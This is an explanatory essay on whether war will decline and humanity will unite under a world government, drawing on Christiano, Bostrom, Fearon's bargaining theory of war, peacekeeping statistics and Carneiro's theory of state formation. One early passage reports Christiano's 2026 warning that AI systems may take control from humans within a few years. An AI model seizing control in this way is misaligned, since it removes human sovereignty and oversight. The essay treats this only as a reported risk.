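# Will war decline and the world unite politically in the long run?

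## The claim and what its terms mean

War is organised fighting between political communities, and people have long disagreed about whether it will ever stop. One old answer is that it will stop when all of humanity lives under a single government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces this ideal to ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought. Other writers think that separate states can learn to live in peace. Still others think that states, or whatever replaces them, will compete for as long as there is more than one. The question belongs to political philosophy and to international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with each other. More recently, people who try to forecast the far future of humanity have also taken it up.

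One of them is Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety who heads the Alignment Research Center. In October 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, asked him what a good world would look like once AI can do most of what people do. Christiano began with the less cheerful part. He expects groups of humans to go on competing, economically and militarily, and he thinks a world of many states and many economic powers has a long time left to run. In the very long run, though, he expects "something more like strong world government", and he expects humanity to push the rate of war down to very low levels. (Software produced the transcript, so little should hang on any single word of it.)

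His reason is that war is very costly and everybody would like less of it. He therefore sees avoiding war as a problem of how to organise a society so that people can get through their conflicts without those losses, and he expects humanity to solve it eventually. The cost of war isn't enough to support this conclusion, since wars are costly now and states still fight them. The argument depends mostly on the claim that a solution exists and that people, given enough time, will find it and hold on to it.

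Christiano gives no date, and later in the same conversation he remarks that a hundred years is further ahead than he ever thinks. He also measures time partly by how much thinking and arguing people get through, so he says AI could bring the outcome sooner by doing much of that work faster. *A Guide to Solving Global Challenges with Stanford Scholars* (Morgan, 2026) lists the conflicts between Russia and Ukraine and between the United States and Iran among present threats, but these don't count against Christiano's forecast, because he predicted a long period with wars in it. Hardly anything in the next decade could count strongly in favour of such a long-range forecast either, so the case for it has to rely on its mechanism and on very long trends.

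In a series of lectures in November 2026, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that there is a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He said such a takeover would be the end of human sovereignty. His 2023 forecast is therefore best read as describing where humanity ends up if humans stay in charge. Patel had also asked him for a good outcome, and Christiano said he was picturing the best or the most likely of the achievable ones.

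### Three claims in one forecast

The forecast contains at least two claims, that war will decline and that states will unite politically. Most people who hear it will also assume a third, that war will decline because states unite. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Political union is neither necessary nor sufficient for peace. Norway and Sweden shared a king and a foreign policy from 1814 until Norway left in 1905. They have had entirely separate governments since then and have never gone to war with each other. Americans had lived under one constitution for seven decades when they began a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers between 1861 and 1865.

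The Italian poet Dante made the causal claim in the early fourteenth century. He argued that when two rulers of equal rank quarrel, someone with jurisdiction over both must judge between them, and that the world therefore needs one monarch above all the others. A person can accept this argument and still be a pessimist, believing that only a common government could end war and that no such government will ever form. The causal claim could also be false even if war declines and states unite. War might fade first for an unrelated reason, and states that no longer fear each other might then merge.

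Patel asked Christiano why he expected a world government, and Christiano answered by talking about the losses war causes. He seems to see government as the solution, or a large part of it, but he does not quite say so. Any arrangement that let states settle their conflicts without heavy losses would also meet his concern. His argument therefore supports the decline of war much more directly than it supports political unity. Getting from one to the other requires a further premise, that nothing short of a common government would prevent those losses.

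The causal claim could also come out true by definition if only interstate wars counted, which would make it worthless as a forecast. Datasets usually define an interstate war as a war between states that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. A world of 200 states has 19,900 pairs that could fight one, a world of 20 states has 190, and a world with one state has none. Merging all states would therefore end interstate war even if just as many people kept dying, because every remaining war would be a civil war. Any fair test of whether unity brings peace has to count civil wars as well.

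### Words for political unity

Scholars of international relations call the present arrangement anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states, not that there is disorder. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that individuals without a government live in misery, but he did not think the same of states. He reasoned that a state protects the livelihoods of its subjects, so people can live tolerably even when nothing protects states from each other. He also thought that states could form leagues, which would be useful for as long as they lasted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the academic debate is over whether anarchy could ever give way to hierarchy, meaning a world with some authority above the states, and whether that would be desirable.

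The usual test of whether something is a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who in a 1919 lecture defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A state can hold this monopoly despite violent crime, as long as its claim mostly succeeds, because the monopoly means that others may rightfully use force only as far as the state permits, as with self-defence or licensed guards. Nearly two hundred states each hold the monopoly at home, more or less securely, but nobody holds it over all of them, so by this test there is no world state today. The United Nations comes closest to a global authority, but it has no standing army, and each of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto a decision to act.

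The Stanford Encyclopedia defines a world government as all of humankind under one common political authority. This covers bodies of very different power, so it helps to call a world government strong only when it can impose its rules on any state by force. A world state also holds Weber's monopoly over the whole planet, and the political scientist Alexander Wendt has argued that a world state in this sense is inevitable. France might keep an army in its own right under a strong world government, as long as that government could overpower it, but under a world state it could have soldiers only on terms the world state had set. Christiano's phrase includes "something more like", so it commits him to a strong world government at most.

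The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a wider term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify. So could things not ordinarily called governments, such as a superintelligent machine that no rival could challenge, or a moral code that has spread to everybody and requires its followers to favour one another, so that holdouts find it in their interest to join. Bostrom also counts the case in which all advanced cultures come to share fundamentally the same values, and those values together with the people who hold them amount to one agency.

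The term "singleton" is also stricter than "world government" in one respect. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, because it would have rivals at its own level. Nor would a weak world government that member states could defy or dissolve, because it could not protect its own supremacy. On Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every participant would rather not run. A singleton may still contain a great variety of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

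Bostrom predicts that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Because "singleton" is a broad term, more outcomes would fulfil his prediction than would fulfil a prediction of world government. Evidence for a coming singleton is therefore only partial evidence for a government in Christiano's sense.

### What a rate of war measures

"The rate of war" is also ambiguous. It can mean how often wars begin, which researchers count as onsets per year; how many people wars kill, usually given as deaths per 100,000 people per year; or the chance that a very large war breaks out within some period, which no one can observe directly. These measures can move in opposite directions.

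Suppose that 100 wars begin in a century when a billion people are alive. An ordinary war kills 100,000 people, but each war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. In a later century, four billion people are alive. States are more careful, so only 20 wars begin, and an ordinary war still kills 100,000 people. But weapons are more destructive, and each war now has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming the catastrophe.

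| | Early century, no catastrophe | Later century, no catastrophe | Later century, one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars begun per year | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| War deaths per 100,000 people per year | 10 | 0.5 | about 100 |
| Chance, at the start, of at least one catastrophe in the century | about 10% | about 33% | about 33% |

If the later century passed without a catastrophe, a historian at its end would see war onsets down by four fifths and deaths per head down by 95%, and would probably write an optimistic account. Yet the danger of catastrophe would have more than tripled. With 20 wars, each having a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.4. At 400 million deaths each, that makes 160 million expected deaths, compared with about 2 million from ordinary wars. If we include the risk of catastrophe in both centuries, the expected toll doubles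 from about 20 deaths per 100,000 people per year in the early century to about 40 in the later one. If a catastrophe does happen, the later century's recorded death rate is ten times that of the early century, even though wars begin no more often than they would have without it.

Whether war appears to have declined can also depend on whether deaths are divided by population. If the population quadruples while war deaths double, the death rate halves even though twice as many people die. Researchers have good reason to divide by population when studying an individual's risk of violent death, but less reason when studying how often states go to war, since a larger population does not by itself create more governments that could start one.

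Christiano does not say which measure he means. "Fewer wars" suggests the number of wars that start. But if war declines because of the losses it causes, as he argues, then the expected loss should fall, including the loss from rare, enormous wars. This reading is the most demanding and the hardest to check, because a century without a major war would often occur even if the danger remained.

### The main positions

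Forecasts about world government get mixed up with opinions about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia sorts the objections into those about feasibility, desirability and necessity, and the question of desirability bears on a forecast only indirectly: people may resist what they dislike, but plenty of things happen that most people would have voted against. The views that matter most for the long run are these:

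- Christiano expects a long period of competition between states, followed by very little war and something like a strong world government.
- Bostrom thinks a singleton more likely than not, partly because human societies have so far tended towards higher levels of organisation, while Wendt holds that a world state in Weber's sense is where the rivalry of states must lead.
- Immanuel Kant, in the version of his view that has had the most influence, looked for lasting peace in a federation of free republics that would keep their independence.
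- Realists in international relations, such as Kenneth Waltz, hold that under anarchy each state must look after its own security, so that war always remains possible.
- Guive Assadi, a guest on Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, warns of an "evolutionary future", in which competition carries the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen, unless a world government, strong global coordination or a lasting advantage of defence over attack prevents it.
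- Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, argues that a world government may be both more plausible and more desirable than its reputation suggests, against a line of critics who expect it to end in tyranny or in civil war.

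## Why war might be a problem that societies can solve

Christiano told Patel that avoiding war is a "sociotechnological" problem. That description fits only if wars come from obstacles that people could remove. In the influential *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that wars involve a failure to reach a deal, which would include the many wars that leaders seem to choose calmly after weighing what they could win and lose. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree on those terms beforehand. This holds even for a war that one side is glad to have fought. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to find the deal.

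Fearon was partly responding to Waltz's view that anarchy always leaves war possible. He argues that anarchy explains only why states are free to fight, not why they would choose war over a less destructive settlement. If he is right, war is a failure of bargaining, and people can identify and perhaps treat the causes of such failures. The learning view, which Christiano shares, is that societies can find a remedy for each cause.

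### The deals that beat war

Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 1, say a province that they could divide. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability p and B takes it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses cA from the fighting and B loses cB, in the same units as the prize. On average, A gets p − cA from a war, so it should accept any share above that. B gets 1 − p − cB, so it should also accept any share above that, which means letting A have any share below p + cB.

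Any share for A between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better for both sides than war. The width of this interval, called the bargaining range, is cA + cB, the total that war would waste, so the range exists whenever war wastes anything.

Suppose A and B could fight over a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning, and war would cost A 10 and B 15. Fighting would leave A with 50 on average (60 minus 10) and B with 25 (40 minus 15), so both would do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 75. If A gets 62 and B gets 38, A is 12 better off and B is 13 better off than they could expect to be from fighting.

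These costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a government that cares intensely about the province will count the same number of dead soldiers as a smaller cost. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war will then shrink, but it won't disappear. This result rests on assumptions that Fearon considers mild: there is one true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the two can divide the prize finely enough. The deal also doesn't have to be just, and it may amount to extortion, because B has to hand over more when A's army is stronger.

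### Secrets and bluffs

Now suppose the two sides disagree about who would win. A puts its own chance at 0.8, and B puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects 70 from a war and won't take less. B expects 45 (60 minus 15), so it won't let A have more than 55. At least one of them must be wrong, but no split now satisfies both, because the gap between their estimates, worth 40, is larger than the combined cost of war, which is 25.

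Fearon doesn't think that disagreement about who would win is enough to explain a war. Two rational governments with the same facts should agree on the odds, and if they have different facts they could share them. They don't, because each can gain by deceiving the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan's army was better than the Russians realised, and its intelligence service clearly understood Russian weaknesses in the region. Most historians think Japan would have compromised, but its leaders couldn't use what they knew to get a compromise. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have been less likely to win.

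War can also begin between governments that agree exactly on each side's chance of winning. Suppose A still has a 60% chance but doesn't know whether war would cost B 5 or 25, which are equally likely. If A demands 65, B will accept in either case. If A demands 85, B will accept if its cost is 25 and fight if its cost is 5. The larger demand therefore gives A an even chance of getting 85 or a war worth 50 to it. That averages 67.5, which is more than 65, so A rationally accepts a 50% chance of war.

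A learns nothing if B simply announces that it would fight, because a government that dreads war has as much reason to say so as one that doesn't. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Warnings are more credible when a bluffing government would be reluctant to give them, as when a government mobilises its troops or stakes its reputation at home. But Fearon notes that such steps often raise the risk of war themselves.

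### Promises that nobody can enforce

Secrecy explains some wars poorly. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know a good deal about each other. He also thinks secrecy is an odd explanation for the start of the Second World War. British leaders were deeply unsure of Hitler's aims in 1938, and war came as that uncertainty shrank, after they had concluded that he wanted more than they were willing to give.

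Both sides may see a good deal but not trust it to last. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a war now gets both. A would win this year with probability 0.9, but B is growing so fast that A's chance will fall to 0.2 next year. War still costs A 10 and B 15. If A attacks now, it expects 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and 35 next year, because B could then expect 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 from fighting and wouldn't accept less. Waiting is therefore worth at most 135 to A, so A attacks now.

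The war is still a waste. B expects only 5 from it (0.1 × 200 − 15). If B could bind itself to give A 180 over the two years, A would gain 10 compared with fighting and B would gain 15. But B would have to hand over at least 80 of that in the second year, when it could get away with giving 35 or less. A expects this and does not believe the promise. So A fights, even though neither side has any secrets and A need not fear an attack next year. Fearon's general point is that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

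Powell shows that in many such cases, bargaining breaks down when the rising side's power grows, from one period to the next, by more than the amount peace would save. In the example, what B can secure by fighting rises from 5 to 65, a gain of 60, while peace saves only 25. If war destroys a fifth of everything at stake and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, a sudden jump of more than 25 percentage points in one side's odds is enough to cause a war. A slow shift of the same size is less dangerous because the two sides can adjust the terms as they go.

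An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. In a dispute over a single prize of 100, A would attack unless it got at least 65, and B would attack if A got more than 60, so no split would stop both from attacking. Both would prefer peace, but neither could trust the other to keep it. Fearon doubts that the advantage has ever been large enough to cause a war by itself. The leaders of 1914 thought it was very large, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often narrows the range of settlements that both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war more likely to lead to fighting.

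Territory can shift power too. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries fought the Winter War, which Fearon says both clearly wished to avoid.

### Thrones that can't be shared and rulers who don't pay

The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Fearon remarks that doubtless no one thought of letting the candidates take turns. He accepts that a truly indivisible prize could make war rational, but thinks such prizes are rare because one side can usually compensate the other with money or a concession on another issue.

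Powell argues that indivisible prizes are another case of unenforceable promises. If a throne is worth 100 to each of two sides, and A has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, they could draw lots with the same odds. The lottery would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 25 from war after the costs of fighting. But the loser of the draw would still have an army and might not respect the result. Mafia families could hardly rely on courts to enforce such agreements, yet according to Fearon they apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid costly internal wars.

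So far each state has behaved like a single person. In reality, a ruler may start a war that mostly harms other people. A bargaining range would still exist. In the first example, if A's ruler suffered none of the harm, he would want at least 60 instead of 50, and B would still concede up to 75. The range disappears only if the ruler gains something from the war itself.

Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to keep power after a victory than after a settlement. Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that war would destroy a tenth of a prize of 100. A as a whole would do better to accept any settlement above 54 than to fight, and B would do better to concede up to 64. Now suppose the faction in office keeps nine tenths of whatever A gets, and the faction out of office gets the rest. The rulers have a 50% chance of staying in office if they settle and a 90% chance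 if they fight and win. A settlement is then worth half its value to them, and war is worth about 44, so they refuse any settlement below about 89, which is more than B would concede. Their opponents at home could promise to treat them generously if they lost office, but nobody could enforce that promise.

### Remedies and their record

Inspection is the obvious remedy for secrecy. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors check that they were destroying their intermediate-range missiles, and by 1991 they had eliminated nearly 2,700. Inspection failed in Iraq in 2003. United Nations inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States and its allies still invaded, and they found none either. Inspectors can report what they have seen, but they can't easily convince a government with years of reasons for distrust that there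 is nothing left to find.

A mediator can hear in confidence what each side would accept, and can suggest terms that neither side dares to propose. Argentina and Chile came close to war in December 1978 over islands in the Beagle Channel, and Pope John Paul II sent an envoy who persuaded them to accept his mediation. The treaty had to wait until 1984, after the generals who ruled Argentina had fallen from power. In April 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, flew between London and Buenos Aires but failed to prevent a war over the Falkland Islands. The generals had seized the islands at a time of unrest at home, and a retreat would have endangered their hold on power. Their situation was much closer to Powell's problem of the ruling faction than to a misunderstanding.

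Cases like these show that mediation can work but not how often it does. Governments are more likely to invite a mediator when they already want to settle, so a count of successful mediations would overstate how much mediators help. A government that bluffs to its enemy also has a reason to bluff to the mediator.

When states cannot enforce their promises to each other, they need an outsider who can discourage cheating. This has been tried twice in the Sinai peninsula. United Nations troops stood between Egypt and Israel after the 1956 war, but they could stay only as long as Egypt wanted them, so they were little use if its government changed its mind. In May 1967 Egypt told them to leave. They did, and war broke out in June. Under the peace treaty of 1979, Israel gave the Sinai back and Egypt accepted limits on its forces there, which a multinational force outside the United Nations has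 monitored since 1982. Egypt and Israel have not fought a war since the treaty, though American aid to both countries probably deserves much of the credit.

Side payments can make a prize easier to divide. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the United States and Spain went to war that year. Fearon thinks nationalism has made land harder to trade than it was when princes bought and sold it.

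States have also dealt with shifts in power by compensating each other with territory. In the eighteenth century, European governments expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. Russia, Prussia and Austria did this in 1772 by each taking a piece of Poland. They avoided a war with each other, but they did it by taking land from a weaker state, which is hard to describe as a society learning to handle its conflicts.

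When rulers don't suffer from the wars they start, the remedy is to make them answer to people who do. This is one reason some writers expect democracy to bring peace. In August 2013 the British government dropped its plan to join air strikes on Syria after the House of Commons voted against it. The Argentine generals who invaded the Falklands in 1982 had closed their parliament, and they fell from power only after losing the war.

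### Proofs, deposits and machines that keep treaties

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* suggests that technology might weaken some of these obstacles directly. If the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, it would struggle to avoid revealing facts that would help an attacker. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Such proofs, or machine-learning methods that keep the underlying data private, might one day let a government disclose only what matters for the bargain. A reliable lie detector, if anyone ever built one, might let a leader prove that he was ready to fight.

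Assadi also thinks that leaders could hand parts of a negotiation to AI assistants, which might foresee consequences better and handle more complicated deals. This would help with simple mistakes, which Fearon left out of his model but did not dismiss. If leaders were fully rational, they would often take an opponent's stubbornness as a sign of unexpected strength and lower their estimate of their own chances of winning. Fearon did not know of a single clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way in a crisis. An AI assistant that repeatedly prompted leaders to reconsider their opponent's strength might therefore do some good, even without any new cryptography.

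To make governments keep their promises, Assadi borrows a proposal that Jon Hovi and his collaborators made for environmental treaties. Each government deposits a large sum when it signs and loses the money if it breaks the treaty. Assadi sees no reason in principle why a peace treaty couldn't work the same way. In the two-year example, B would save between 45 and 70 by breaking a promise to hand over 80 in the second year, so a deposit of more than 70 would be enough to make B keep the promise. Someone would have to keep the deposit where B's growing army couldn't reach it and decide fairly whether B had cheated.

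A more speculative idea, which he takes from Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the "treaty bot", a robot that rivals build together and that enforces their agreement by itself. The rivals would then have to trust software that their enemies had helped to write. The Underhanded C Contest of 2015 suggests how hard that could be. Its entrants write programs that look innocent to expert readers but do something malicious. That year the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, and asked for warhead inspection software that would compare a measurement of an object with a trusted reference and report only whether the object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping the real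 weapons.

Formally verifiable software might have blocked that trick, but it would not rule out every misunderstanding about what the software was meant to do. Assadi concludes that nobody should be very confident that future technology will favour openness over deception. He is equally cautious about the claim that very advanced AI systems will coordinate easily by showing each other their code. If they are larger versions of today's systems, they may learn as little about each other from code as we learn about a person from a brain scan.

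### What peacekeepers have achieved

The best numerical evidence for the learning view comes from peacekeeping. Page Fortna, who wrote *Does Peacekeeping Work?*, says clearly that it does. According to her interview with Legatis (2011) in *Q&A*, countries with peacekeepers run about half the risk of returning to armed conflict. She says that peacekeepers increase the disadvantages of returning to war and the rewards of peace, and ease each side's fears about the other's intentions. In the bargaining model, this means they widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war and make promises easier to believe.

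Barbara Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Fortna later reviewed the research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020). They found that many studies link peacekeepers with less violence, and they think researchers should now ask how, when and why peacekeeping works. They also discuss the limits of the statistics. One is that the United Nations does not choose where to send troops at random. A simple comparison would overstate the peacekeepers' effect if they went where peace would have held anyway, and understate it if they went to the most dangerous places.

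Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, tried to estimate the total effect of peacekeeping across many countries. They built a statistical model of how it changes the chances that an internal conflict starts, escalates, continues or returns, then used the model to simulate the years 2001 to 2013 under different policies. They estimate that if the United Nations had spent US$200 billion on missions with strong mandates, it would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two thirds and saved 150,000 lives compared with a world without peacekeeping. That is about US$1.3 million per life saved.

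*U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This*, a plainer account of this work published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, estimates that three to four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013 if the United Nations had stopped all peacekeeping in 2001. This claim is more modest than the figure of two thirds, and perhaps more useful, because it concerns missions that actually existed rather than a policy that the United Nations never tried.

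A peacekeeping mission's mandate seems to matter a great deal. *Simulating the Effect of Peacekeeping Operations 2010–2035* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2011), which used data from 1970 to 2008 in an earlier simulation, found a strong effect only for missions with robust mandates. All of these results come from simulated histories, so they can be no more reliable than the statistical model behind them. If the conflicts that received strong missions differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure, the estimates could be much too high or much too low.

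Peacekeepers can also stop the fighting without settling the dispute. *Peacekeeping*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, rejects the idea that peacekeepers help the parties make peace as largely wishful thinking. In Cyprus, for example, United Nations troops have been present since 1964 but did not prevent the Turkish invasion of 1974. The ceasefire line has been mostly quiet since then, but the two sides still have no settlement, and the quiet may even have made one seem less urgent.

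The simulations cover only conflicts within countries, so they give no reason to think that peacekeepers could restrain a great power, especially one that can veto the mission in the Security Council. Peacekeeping is therefore good evidence that outsiders can reduce a common kind of war, but poor evidence about the rare, enormous wars that could account for most war deaths.

### Whether learning favours peace

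The bargaining model shows that war is wasteful, but people will not necessarily learn to avoid it, because they also learn how to deceive and fight. Before 1904, Japan's intelligence service learned a great deal about Russia while Russia learned less about Japan, so the two countries' expectations about a war moved further apart. Better weapons can reduce an attacker's losses or make a surprise attack decisive. New technology can also shift power between states faster than they can renegotiate, and some people worry that advanced AI could do this.

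Even making war more terrible does not necessarily make it less likely. In the earlier case, A has a 60% chance of victory and does not know whether war would cost B 5 or 25. If B's costs doubled to 10 or 50, A could safely demand 70. If A instead demanded the whole prize, B would give in if its cost were 50 and fight if it were 10, so A would get 75 on average. A still prefers the gamble, and the chance of war is still one in two, because A still does not know which cost B faces.

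Peace also has costs, which the simple model leaves out. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. He feared that this expense would drive the country to war or into some form of dictatorship, and he wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. Powell uses the letter to show that a state may prefer to fight if permanent deterrence costs more than an attempt to remove the threat. The United States did not attack. Still, a settlement is a weaker alternative to war if both sides must guard it with ever larger armies.

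Some wars may also be a matter of luck. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is a bit like explaining why a coin came up heads. Societies can still change the odds. If ten serious crises occur in a century and each has a 5% chance of becoming a war, the chance of at least one war is about 40%. Cutting the risk in each crisis to 0.5% lowers that chance to about 5% per century, but it is still about 40% over a thousand years. Keeping the rate of war very low would require both better handling of crises and fewer of them.

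One advantage of the learning view is that enemies have a reason to work together on methods that help them find a deal, since these benefit both sides, whereas a trick that deceives a rival helps only one. Assadi notes that people already go to considerable trouble to make themselves easy to trust, for example by protecting their reputations. It is therefore reasonable to expect progress against war over a very long time, especially where the main obstacle is secrecy or error.

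The problem of trusting promises seems harder to solve, because better information does not help when everyone already knows that one side will later want to break the deal. States can try to slow shifts in power, make defence easier or put something valuable in neutral hands. An authority strong enough to make both sides keep a deal looks like a more complete solution, but all 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 broke out in countries whose governments were supposed to be able to do this.

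## Why political units might merge until one is left

States that can't trust each other's promises have a reason to want an authority above them, but they may never create one. The best evidence that they might is that political units have been merging for thousands of years. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State* (2005), estimated that the world had about half a million independent polities around 1500 BC, more than at any other time. Most were single villages. He counted 193 in 2005, and thought the trend would clearly unite the world politically if it ran to its end.

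The number of political units in 1500 BC is an estimate, and in 1978 Carneiro had put the peak at 600,000 units around 1000 BC. Still, the fall since then is so large that no plausible correction would turn it into a rise. The forecast depends on what caused the fall and whether that cause still operates.

### Nowhere to run

Productive farming is not enough to create a state. In 1953 Carneiro went to live among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose independent village had about 145 people. They got more food from their land and labour than the Inca, who had an empire of some ten million people. Archaeologists then tended to think that farming led to states more or less automatically, because spare food freed some people to become potters, priests and eventually rulers.

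*A Theory of the Origin of the State* (Carneiro, 1970) compares the Amazon basin with the coast of Peru. Villages in both places grew, split and fought. The Amazon had plenty of forest to clear, and even in its more crowded areas villages stood at least 10 or 15 miles apart. Villages there fought for revenge, women and prestige, and hardly ever for land. A beaten village could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before. The winners therefore had nobody to rule, and war scattered the villages and kept them independent.

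On the Peruvian coast, short rivers run from the Andes to the sea through some of the driest desert in the world. Villages multiplied until they filled the good land in each valley. People then farmed that land harder, built terraces and irrigation channels, and began to fight over it. Villagers who lost could not easily flee, because mountains, desert, sea or other villages surrounded them. They could often stay only if they paid tribute or accepted the winner's rule, and to pay tribute they had to grow more food. Conquest therefore created the surplus that the older theory had taken for granted.

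Chiefdoms, which are groups of villages under one chief, then fought each other in the same way. The strongest took over whole valleys and became kingdoms, and eventually one empire ruled all of Peru. Carneiro called this the circumscription theory because the farmland had sharp boundaries. It also fits the Nile, the Indus, Mesopotamia and the Valley of Mexico, where deserts or mountains enclosed the farmland.

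The Maya and the Olmec of Central America built complex societies without such barriers, so they did not fit the theory. Carneiro came to think that rich soil or good fishing could draw people together until their neighbours blocked escape much as a desert would. Some of the defeated could still escape, so states took longer to form.

He also changed his mind about how the first chiefs gained power. In *The Circumscription Theory* (Carneiro, 2012), he doubted that most chiefdoms arose when one village conquered its neighbours one after another. He thought it more likely that several villages formed an alliance and gave a war leader the power of life and death until the fighting ended. As wars became more frequent, the leader had more chances to strengthen his position, and warriors loyal to him eventually helped him keep it in peacetime. If this is right, villages often lost their independence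 to an ally, and a temporary command could become a permanent government that nobody had agreed to.

A polity built by conquest could still break apart. When Spaniards visited the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, in 1560, one of its subject chiefdoms had stopped paying tribute, and the paramount chief asked them to help force it back under his rule. He had left defeated chiefs in office, which was convenient but gave them the means to rebel. Half a century later the chief Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, had replaced defeated chiefs with his own brothers and sons.

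### Selection and upward sweeps

Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, argues that large polities could hold together well enough to keep winning because war between societies favours customs and institutions that make large numbers of people cooperate. His argument is based on the theory of multilevel selection, which *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* contrasts with older theories that stressed either the benefits of having a state or the state's usefulness in war.

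Suppose two societies of equal size each contain some people who pay taxes and fight when called, and others who shirk. Shirkers do better in both, so over a generation the share of contributors falls from 60% to 55% in one society and from 30% to 25% in the other. Across both, it falls from 45% to 40%. But the first society is better at war. If it conquers the second and imposes its customs there, the overall share rises to 55%, even though the share had been falling within each society.

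On this account, war merges political units and also produces the institutions that hold them together. If only one unit were left, it would have no rivals, so nothing outside it would eliminate bad institutions.

Political growth has also been very uneven. The sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn and his colleagues find that in every system of interacting polities, one polity becomes large and powerful and then declines. Occasionally one outgrows all earlier polities in its system, which *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* calls an upward sweep. *Upward Sweeps of Empire and City Growth* lists five: Akkadian-Egyptian, West Asian-Mediterranean, Islamic, Mongol and modern. Britain's empire was the largest in the modern sweep. Research on cities suggests why growth follows this pattern. According to *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, cities seem to reach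 a maximum size that none can exceed until conditions change, and the same may be true of polities.

The distance over which a ruler could govern may have limited the size of polities. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) measured the areas of large polities over five thousand years and found a sudden, lasting increase around 600 BC. Taagepera links it to Persia, which gave its provincial governors considerable power but kept them from becoming independent princes, partly by sending messages quickly through relay stations. China later divided authority in each province among three officials who watched one another. Taagepera suspects that another jump in size began between 1600 and 1800, helped by the compass and later the telegraph.

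If distance once limited the size of political units, it should limit them much less now. A government can send an order anywhere on Earth in about a second and fly soldiers to most places within a day or two. The planet is no longer too big for a world government, though one may still be impossible for political reasons.

### Where the line points

If Carneiro's count fell at a constant rate from 500,000 in 1500 BC to 193 in 2005, it halved about every 310 years. At that rate it would reach one around AD 4350. Carneiro did not offer this date as a forecast. When an interviewer asked him in 2005 how long a world state would take, he said hundreds of years, or maybe thousands.

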